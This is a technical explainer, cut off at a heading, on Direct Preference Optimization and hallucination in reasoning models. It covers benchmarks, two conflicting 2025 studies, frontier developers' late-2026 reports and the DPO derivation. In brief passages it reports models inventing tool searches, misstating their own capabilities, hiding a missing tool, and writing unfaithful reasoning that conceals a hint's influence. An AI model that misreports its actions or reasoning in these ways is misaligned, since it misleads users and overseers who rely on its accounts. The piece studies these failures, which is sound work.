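# Direct Preference Optimization for reducing hallucinations in reasoning models: how it works and where the evidence is mixed

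## What is a hallucination in a reasoning model, and how is it measured?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on pairs of responses to the same prompt. One response in each pair is marked as better, and the model learns to favor it. Researchers have used DPO to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that a model presents as fact but that are false or unsupported by its input or the available evidence. Hallucinations are harder to reduce in reasoning models because these models write a long intermediate text before they answer, and a hallucination can appear anywhere in it.

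A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

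Two kinds of training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and online reinforcement learning, produce most reasoning models. SFT trains a model to reproduce example responses, here long chains of thought with their answers. When a stronger model wrote the examples, this is called distillation. In each round of online reinforcement learning, the current model writes several new responses to each question, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), takes each response's reward, subtracts the average reward for the group of responses to the same question, and divides by the group's standard deviation. For mathematics, the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is right. DPO can learn from a stored file of response pairs, with no new sampling during training.

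### Four failures that share a name

In an invented example, a user uploads a photograph of an old stone bridge with a plaque that reads "Opened 1894, closed to traffic 1962". The user asks a model with no search tool how many years the bridge carried traffic and who designed it. The right answers are 68 years and Ada Holm, whose name is not on the plaque.

The model may state a false fact in its answer, such as that James Orr designed the bridge. Question-answering benchmarks mostly count errors of this kind. Or it may write, halfway through its chain of thought, that a train is crossing the bridge, when the photograph shows no train. This is an ungrounded step, meaning a reasoning step that asserts something the question, image, document or tool output does not support. The final answer of 68 years is still correct, so a check on final answers misses the error. An ungrounded step can also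 be right by luck. If the model writes that the plaque names Ada Holm, it has the right designer but is wrong about what the plaque says.

The model may also read both dates correctly and invent no source, but subtract 1894 from 1962 and get 78 instead of 68. Studies often count arithmetic errors and other invalid inferences as hallucinations, even though better knowledge of bridges would not prevent them. A model can also invent its use of a tool, writing that it searched the county archive and found Orr's drawings there when it had no means of searching anything.

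Developers classify hallucinations differently. Anthropic's system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model reports separate tests for "factual" and "input" hallucinations, according to a summary titled *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

Faithfulness, a separate property from all of these, is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Suppose the user adds, "I think it was Orr," and the model answers "Orr" because of that hint, but its chain of thought gives the shape of the arches as the reason. The reasoning is unfaithful even if every sentence about the arches is true. Conversely, if the slip to 78 in the subtraction did produce the model's answer, that reasoning is wrong but faithful. Comparing a chain of thought with evidence therefore can't settle whether it is faithful. Researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing the hint and seeing whether the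 answer changes.

### How researchers count them

Factual precision is the share of a response's checkable claims that evidence supports. FActScore, a method from 2023, uses a language model to split a text into short single-fact claims and checks each against a source such as Wikipedia. VeriScore, from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims and checks them using web search. Suppose the model writes that the bridge is stone, that it opened in 1894, that it closed to traffic in 1962 and that Orr designed it. If only the claim about Orr is unsupported, precision is 75%. Leaving that claim out raises precision to 100%, but the response then omits half of what the user asked for. Precision therefore needs to be paired with a measure of coverage, so VeriScore also compares the number of supported claims with a target number. Researchers usually apply both methods to the final response, which doesn't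 mention the imaginary train.

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) measures hallucination in image descriptions. Its basic form gives the percentage of objects named in a description that are absent from the image, so lower is better. A second form gives the percentage of sentences that name at least one absent object. If the photograph shows a boat, a bench and a person, and the model mentions these plus a train, its basic score is 25%. The standard version covers only 80 kinds of everyday object, which do not include bridges or plaques. It does not penalise a misread date on a plaque or a boat described in the wrong colour.

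The tool hallucination rate is the share of test prompts on which a model calls a tool it does not have, or reports output that no tool returned. Researchers typically withhold the tool a task needs, so the right response is to say that the tool is missing. Training a model to reason can raise this rate. A model that never calls a tool or reports tool output would score perfectly, so the rate is hard to interpret without a second test in which the needed tool is available.

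Entailment scoring checks whether a given piece of evidence implies each sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose the evidence is a plaque that gives an opening date of 1894 but doesn't name a designer. The plaque implies "it opened in 1894" and contradicts "it opened in 1904." It neither implies nor contradicts "Orr designed it," so this invention gets the same label as "Wait, let me check," which makes no factual claim. Entailment scores therefore don't penalize inventions about matters the evidence doesn't cover.

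Most studies also rely on a model judge, a language model that marks a response as correct or incorrect, usually with a reference answer to compare it against. A judge can accept a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trivia question whose listed answer is "Abode of Peace", an alias of Brunei. A plain comparison of words would mark "Brunei" wrong. But a judge cannot easily correct an error in the answer key. One of the paper's worked examples lists Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band founded by Jelly Roll Morton. The paper's judge, Qwen3-32B, was also one of the models under test.

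### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Hallucination in reasoning models became a prominent question in April 2025, when OpenAI published the system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the older o1. It also gave more correct answers because it made more claims overall. These results prompted two studies, which reached different conclusions.

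Yao and colleagues sorted existing reasoning models by how developers had trained them: SFT followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, or SFT alone. They compared each with a non-reasoning counterpart on SimpleQA (4,326 hard factual questions, written to defeat GPT-4) and on TriviaQA (17,944 easier ones, with the accompanying Wikipedia excerpts removed so that the model had to rely on memory). These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

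| Training | Counterpart → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| SFT only | LLaMA-3.1-8B → its R1 distillation | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
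| SFT only | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained with both stages improved on both benchmarks. Scores mostly fell for the three trained with reinforcement learning alone, and the average over the two benchmarks fell for all five distilled models. These results support the authors' conclusion that the answer depends on the training stages.

The comparisons in the table are less uniform than they look. In the two-stage group, only GLM-4-Z1-32B was compared with its own base model, and it gained little. DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller GLM model were each compared with a finished chat model. The fourth, Qwen3-32B, was compared with itself with reasoning mode switched off, which tests the effect of writing a chain of thought but not the effect of training. The study used models trained by others, so training data and methods vary along with the stages.

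Accuracy is also an awkward stand-in for hallucination, since refusals, inventions and missing responses all count as wrong. Among DeepMath-Zero's wrong outputs on TriviaQA, the judge found 14.7% stuck in "flaw repetition", circling the same faulty thought, sometimes until the model ran out of room. These outputs make up almost 10% of all questions, so looping might explain up to half of the model's 20-point drop. In another 4.3% of wrong outputs, the final answer did not match the chain of thought, compared with 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. This mismatch is the study's closest measure of unfaithful reasoning, though it catches only cases where the text visibly contradicts itself.

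Yao and colleagues then looked at calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. They asked each question ten times, took the share of responses that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence, and compared it with how often that answer was right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but grew by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero and by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B. They also ruled out the explanation that heavier retraining erases more knowledge, because the weights of GLM-4-Z1-32B had moved almost 300 times as far from their starting point, on average, as those of DeepMath-Zero, the model that lost twenty points.

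### The case against rewarding only the outcome

Li and Ng (2025) take the opposite view in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (previously circulated as *The Hallucination Dilemma*). They compared six pairs of models on three benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which probes common misconceptions; HalluQA, which is in Chinese; and the question-answering part of HaluEval, where the model picks the correct one of two candidate answers. Reasoning models did worse throughout. DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.2% on TruthfulQA against 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 51.8% against 70.6% on HaluEval. Yao and colleagues compared the same two models and found that R1 improved on V3. R1 may well have become better at recalling obscure facts but worse at resisting plausible falsehoods, which is a different skill. Its factual precision on long answers is also lower than V3's.

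To find the source of the errors, Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval cases that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. In most of them, R1 made a mistake in an intermediate reasoning step. In the next largest group, its reasoning was sound but its final answer was wrong. Li and Ng attribute the errors to rewards that depend only on the final answer.

The first cause is a noisy training signal. Let $p$ be the probability that a sampled response is correct, with reward 1 if it is and 0 if not. An incorrect sample then contributes nothing to the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model). The variance of the gradient estimate is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and the square of its mean to $p^2$, so the ratio of variance to squared mean is $(1-p)/p$. When one response in a hundred is correct, that ratio is 99, and the model goes long stretches without changing, then changes abruptly.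 The second cause is forced randomness. To find rare correct answers, the model must keep spreading probability over untested answers, many of which are false. The third is that the model can get stuck on a confident wrong answer. If it always gives the same wrong answer, its reward is always zero, so the gradient is zero and training can't correct it.

The arguments about the noisy signal and the dead end are mathematically sound, but they explain why a model might fail to unlearn a falsehood, not why training would add new ones. The argument about randomness comes closer, but its proof is circular because it assumes that exploration is needed. The same reward also creates a simpler incentive to guess, since "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, and a guess might be right.

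Li and Ng's experiments do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. Four of the six reasoning models were distillations, trained on R1's chains of thought by SFT alone. Some scores are also too low to measure factual knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter distillation scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where random guessing would score 50%, which suggests that many of its outputs contained no usable choice. In Li and Ng's own results, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, beat the non-reasoning GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

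Their remedy is Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), which adds a check on every reasoning sentence to GRPO. Each training question comes with passages from Wikipedia. A verifier, the entailment model HHEM-2.1, gives a sentence 1 if the passages imply it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The reward for a whole response is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j),$$

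where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 or 0 and $z_1,\dots,z_N$ are the sentences of the reasoning. GRPO turns this into an advantage, a positive or negative weight that says whether to make the response more or less likely. FSPO then flips the sign for individual sentences. If a response about the bridge does well overall but contains a sentence that contradicts the evidence, training makes the rest more likely and that sentence less so. A true sentence in a bad response gets the reverse treatment.

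Li and Ng trained on 2,000 questions that require several facts and about 8,000 mathematics problems, using ordinary GRPO for the mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Base's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, also rose, from 35.7% to 75.5%. Part of any gain over an untrained base model comes from learning to answer in the required format, so the fairer comparison is with plain GRPO on the same data. For this one starting model, FSPO scored higher than plain GRPO on both HaluEval and MATH-500. Its reasoning sentences also scored higher for factuality, but FSPO trains directly on that measure.

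### What developers report in late 2026

The published figures for current frontier models are hard to interpret. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't define the benchmark. The figures appear in a table about alignment, and the announcement also reports that Astra was about a third as likely as Sol to misstate its own capabilities in one evaluation. Since the benchmark rates differ by about the same factor, the benchmark probably counts false claims about what the model can do, such as the claimed search of the county archive, and has little to do with errors about facts such as who designed a bridge.

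Astra's reported rate also changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day, according to archived copies of the announcement that Forlini (2026) compared in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is as large as the rate itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to her that the system card omits even the number of test items.

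The card does describe a test of factual errors. OpenAI reran conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as containing a mistake, then measured how often the new response repeated that mistake or contained any error at all. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than Sol, with the largest gains at low reasoning settings. Because the conversations come from earlier models' failures, the error rates are far higher than in everyday use, and the selection may make a newer model look better than it is. A separate test gave the models a task that needed web search while the search tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's final message failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra's. GPT-6.2, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), followed in November.

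Anthropic reports a pattern similar to o3's for its Mythos 5.1 model. On factual questions without access to sources, the model abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower.

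## How does DPO turn preference pairs into a training loss?

In one preference pair, the prompt might ask who designed the bridge in the photograph, and a labeler might choose the response "The plaque doesn't name a designer" and reject "James Orr". DPO turns thousands of such pairs into a loss, a single number that training reduces by adjusting the model's weights. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from an older and more laborious method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

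RLHF has three stages. SFT first produces a model that can do the task. A second network, the reward model, then learns from preference pairs to score responses. Finally, online reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains the first model to produce responses that score higher. Rafailov and colleagues found an algebraic shortcut that removes the separate reward model and the need to sample responses during training, but in theory still aims for the same final model.

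### From preferences to rewards

The derivation starts with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeler preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

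The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%. DPO relies on the fact that adding 10 to the reward of every response to the same prompt changes none of these chances.

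### Reward minus a penalty

RLHF looks for the policy, meaning the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, that does best on

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ writes $y$ after seeing $x$. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model produced by SFT. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over responses sampled from the policy. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving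 away from the reference model.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The KL divergence is the average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is $0.9\log 1.8+0.1\log 0.2\approx 0.37$, using natural logarithms. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

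### The best possible policy

This maximization has an exact solution. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through it in small steps, which go roughly as follows. For one prompt, the reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the policy's responses, so they fit under a single average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

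The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence, but the terms in its denominator don't add up to 1 over all responses, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing each by their total repairs this. Call the total $Z(x)$ and the repaired distribution $\pi^*$:

$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

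The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal (Gibbs' inequality). The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and then rescaled so that they sum to 1.

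Suppose the reference model, when asked about the designer, outputs "Orr" 80% of the time and "The plaque doesn't name a designer" 20% of the time, and these answers have rewards 0 and 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the honest answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^{2}\approx 7.39$, from 0.2 to 1.48, while the invented answer's weight stays at 0.8. Dividing by the total, $Z=2.28$, gives the honest answer a probability of 65% and the invented one 35%.

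$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, so it is easy to compute when there are only two. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write $10^{100}$ different twenty-token responses, which is too many to sum over. So although the formula for $\pi^*$ had been known for years, nobody could use it directly to train a language model.

### How the reward drops out

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

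$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is as hard to compute as before, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser):

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

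The two-answer example confirms this. The honest answer's probability rose from 20% to 65%, which gives $0.5\log(0.65/0.2) \approx 0.59$. The invented answer's probability fell from 80% to 35%, which gives about −0.41. Both numbers are below the true rewards of 1 and 0 by $\beta\log Z$, or about 0.41, so the difference between them is still 1.

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ remains unknown, so DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Each of the two terms inside $\sigma$ then becomes an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It is positive for a response that training has made more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative for one that training has made less likely. DPO looks for the weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible, which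 is the same as minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the dataset. The loss for one pair, $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)$ for short, has the same form as the loss RLHF uses to train its reward model. DPO still fits a reward model, but the language model itself serves as that model. Lambert says people often misunderstand this point.

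Rafailov and colleagues prove that a reward of this form can express everything that labelers care about. Rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and each such family contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

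### What a training step changes

The gradient says how each pair moves the weights. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, so

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

(The appendix to the 2023 paper swaps the chosen and rejected responses in this calculation, but the formula in its main text is right.) Training steps go against the gradient, so the bracket on the right pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. When training begins, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. If the implicit rewards rank a pair in the wrong order, its weight rises towards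 1. If they rank it in the right order by a wide margin, its weight falls towards 0 and the pair has little further effect.

"Wrong order" here refers to the implicit rewards, not the policy's own probabilities. A policy can give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one and still have the pair in the right order, as long as the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the chosen one's is lower than under the reference model.

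The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without such a weight. This baseline has no mechanism to stop lowering a response's probability. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when", repeated dozens of times.

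### One pair, worked through

Take $\beta=0.1$ and a single pair with these log-probabilities:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Policy, partway through training | −39 | −41 |
| Change | +1 | −3 |
| Implicit reward | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The log-probabilities are large and negative because any exact wording of a sentence is improbable, but the loss depends only on how much they change during training. The margin, or difference between the implicit rewards, is $0.1-(-0.3)=0.4$. The modeled probability that the labeler prefers the chosen response is therefore $\sigma(0.4)\approx 0.60$, and the loss is $-\log 0.60\approx 0.51$. Before training, the margin was 0, the modeled probability was 0.50 and the loss was 0.69. The pair's weight in the gradient has also dropped from 0.50 to 0.40.

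Lambert's code shortens the calculation to a few lines. The log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses is 2 for the policy and −2 for the reference model. Subtracting the second from the first gives 4, and multiplying by β = 0.1 again gives 0.4.

The fall in the loss understates how much the model's behavior has changed. Under the reference model, the rejected response was $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as likely as the chosen one, and now the chosen response is more likely by the same factor. Lowering the loss to 0.1 would require a margin of 2.25, which means changing the odds between the two responses by a factor of about six billion from their value under the reference model. Training can reach such a margin in different ways, including by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a much larger factor.

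### What the derivation assumes

The algebra is exact, but it depends on conditions that real data and models don't fully meet. One is that a single reward scale underlies all the labels. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data* that this rules out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Liu and colleagues point out that standard DPO also assumes all labelers share the same preferences, which tilts the model towards the majority. If 60% of labelers like a confident guess about the designer and 40% like an admission of ignorance, the best-fitting reward scores the guess 0.41 higher, and the trained model can't represent the two groups separately.

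Labels that always agree cause a different problem. If a fact-checking program always marks the true response as better, no finite reward fits the labels, because the Bradley-Terry probability reaches 1 only when the reward gap is infinite. The loss can therefore always fall a little further. Each label also records only which response was better, not by how much, so a response rejected for inventing a designer counts the same as one rejected for a clumsy phrase.

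The preference pairs also have to cover the responses that the policy might end up giving, a condition called coverage. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes DPO as a form of offline reinforcement learning, without exploration. The KL penalty in the original objective is an average over the policy's own responses, but DPO only compares probabilities on the responses in its dataset.

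A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each and never produces a third, and labelers have no preference between the two. A policy that gives them 45% each has lowered both by the same factor, so the margin is zero and the loss is at its minimum. The remaining 10% goes to the third response, which appears in no preference pair. Because the reference model gave that response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy is infinitely bad under the original objective. Song and colleagues use a similar counterexample to prove that DPO needs global coverage, a limit on how much more likely any possible policy could make any response than the reference model does. Online reinforcement learning needs such a limit only for policies near the reference model, because it measures the KL penalty on fresh samples during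 training.

Language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so this infinity doesn't occur in practice, but DPO can still move a model far from its reference model. When Song and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, DPO moved it to a KL divergence of 69 from the reference. When they added a penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled samples, the divergence fell to 49, and the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries rose from 44% to 51%. On factual questions, this drift could introduce new errors. Training on pairs that reject "Orr" may shift some of Orr's probability to a third designer whom no labeler has seen.

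The derivation also assumes that the policy can reach $\pi^*$. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the exact solution assumes a "tabular" policy, which can set the probability of each response separately. A real model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others.

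Their counterexample has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number $\theta$. The probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so anything that raises A lowers B. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where each response has a probability of one third. Nearly all the pairs compare A with C. Labelers correctly prefer A, so DPO raises $\theta$, which makes B, the best response, less likely. With $\beta=10$, the fitted $\theta$ is about 0.1, which gives A 36.7%, B 30.1% and C 33.2%, and the average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.97. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the labels contain no errors beyond the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model allows. Maximizing the reward directly would have lowered $\theta$.

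I would be cautious about the size of the effect, because a one-parameter model has almost no flexibility and the analysis is accurate only for large $\beta$, well above the usual 0.1.

The example proves that training on correctly labeled pairs can make a model worse, but it doesn't show that this is common. The mix of comparisons matters because a large number of easy pairs can lower the probability of a good answer that appears in only a few pairs.

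Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, question the target itself. From the formula for $\pi^*$,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference model favors the rejected response strongly enough, the first term on the right outweighs the second, and even the optimal policy ranks the rejected response higher. This happens in the two-answer example if $\beta$ is 1 instead of 0.5, because the honest answer then reaches only 40%. In the worked pair, the chosen response starts 2 units behind, so with $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy ranks it higher if the reward gap is above 0.2, which means labelers prefer it more than 55% of the time. If it started 30 units behind, the gap would have to exceed 3, which means labelers would have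 to prefer it more than 95% of the time.

The substitution that produces the DPO loss works whichever response $\pi^*$ favors, and with unlimited data and a fully flexible policy, DPO and RLHF arrive at the same $\pi^*$. Yang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the two methods pursue different objectives whenever this condition fails. The condition is still useful because it identifies cases in which training fully achieves its objective and "Orr" remains the most likely answer.

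### "Better" means whatever the labels mean

The loss for a pair depends on four log-probabilities, the number $\beta$, and the label marking which response was preferred. None of these records whether either response is true. If every label were reversed, DPO would train the model towards the responses it previously learned to avoid. DPO reduces hallucination only to the extent that the chosen responses contain fewer hallucinations than the rejected ones and the model learns this difference rather than another, such as length or tone.

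The meaning of "better" varied across the 2023 experiments. In the first, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier labeled the pairs, so "better" meant "more positive". Over 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores.

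The team trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model and the largest in the study, on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In single-turn dialogue, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations roughly matched a method that needs much more computation, which samples 128 responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

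GPT-4 judged the summaries on how well they covered the important points and the dialogue on helpfulness. Rafailov and colleagues did not measure hallucination or test reasoning models. One of their sample conversations suggests that helpfulness ratings can miss false claims. Asked for help with an essay on the civil rights movement, the DPO model wrote that African Americans were then the dominant ethnic group in the United States. GPT-4 rated this response more helpful than the one human labelers had chosen, which made no such claim and asked what the essay should cover.

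The human labels also had problems. In one test example, the prompt is to add 7 and 2, and the response marked as chosen is "11". The DPO model answered nine, then explained an "arithmetic-prefix method" that it had apparently made up. GPT-4 rated "11" as the better response, describing it as direct and accurate.

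## What do the reference model and the regularisation strength do?

The labels in a preference dataset determine which responses DPO favors. Before training, the developer chooses the regularisation strength, β, and the frozen reference model against which DPO measures every change. These two choices largely determine how far the model moves towards the favored responses.

### The same three answers at different values of β

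Suppose a user asks who designed a certain bridge. The reference model gives the false answer James Orr 60% of the time, the correct answer Ada Holm 30% of the time, and "I don't know" 10% of the time. The rewards for these answers are 0, 1 and 0.5. As derived above, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At β = 1 the three weights are 0.6, $0.3e\approx 0.815$ and $0.1e^{0.5}\approx 0.165$. They sum to 1.58, so the correct answer's probability is 0.815/1.58, or about 52%.

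| β | Orr (false) | Holm (correct) | "I don't know" | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 52% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 3% | 92% | 4% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.19 |

β works like a price per unit of KL divergence. Moving from the second row to the third raises the average reward by 0.38 and the divergence by 0.80. At a price of 1 that is a bad trade, but at a price of 0.25 it costs only 0.20. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

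Lowering β below 1 makes the model abstain less here. As β falls, an answer gains probability only while its reward is above the policy's average reward. At β = 1 that average is already 0.57, and the reward for abstaining is 0.5.

### What β does in an actual training run

These percentages describe an exact optimum, which a real run doesn't reach. The run ends after a limited number of steps, and it uses preference labels instead of rewards. If the labels always favor the true answer, the optimal policy gives that answer all the probability, whatever β is.

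In such a run, β mainly determines when a pair stops influencing the model, and a smaller β delays that point. A pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.1 by the time the margin reaches 2.2. To reach that margin, the log-probability gap between the two responses has to change by 4.4 units if β is 0.5, by 22 if it is 0.1, and by 220 if it is 0.01. The learning rate and the number of steps also limit how far the model moves, so models trained with the same β in different studies can end up at very different distances from their reference models.

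### Facts the model doesn't know

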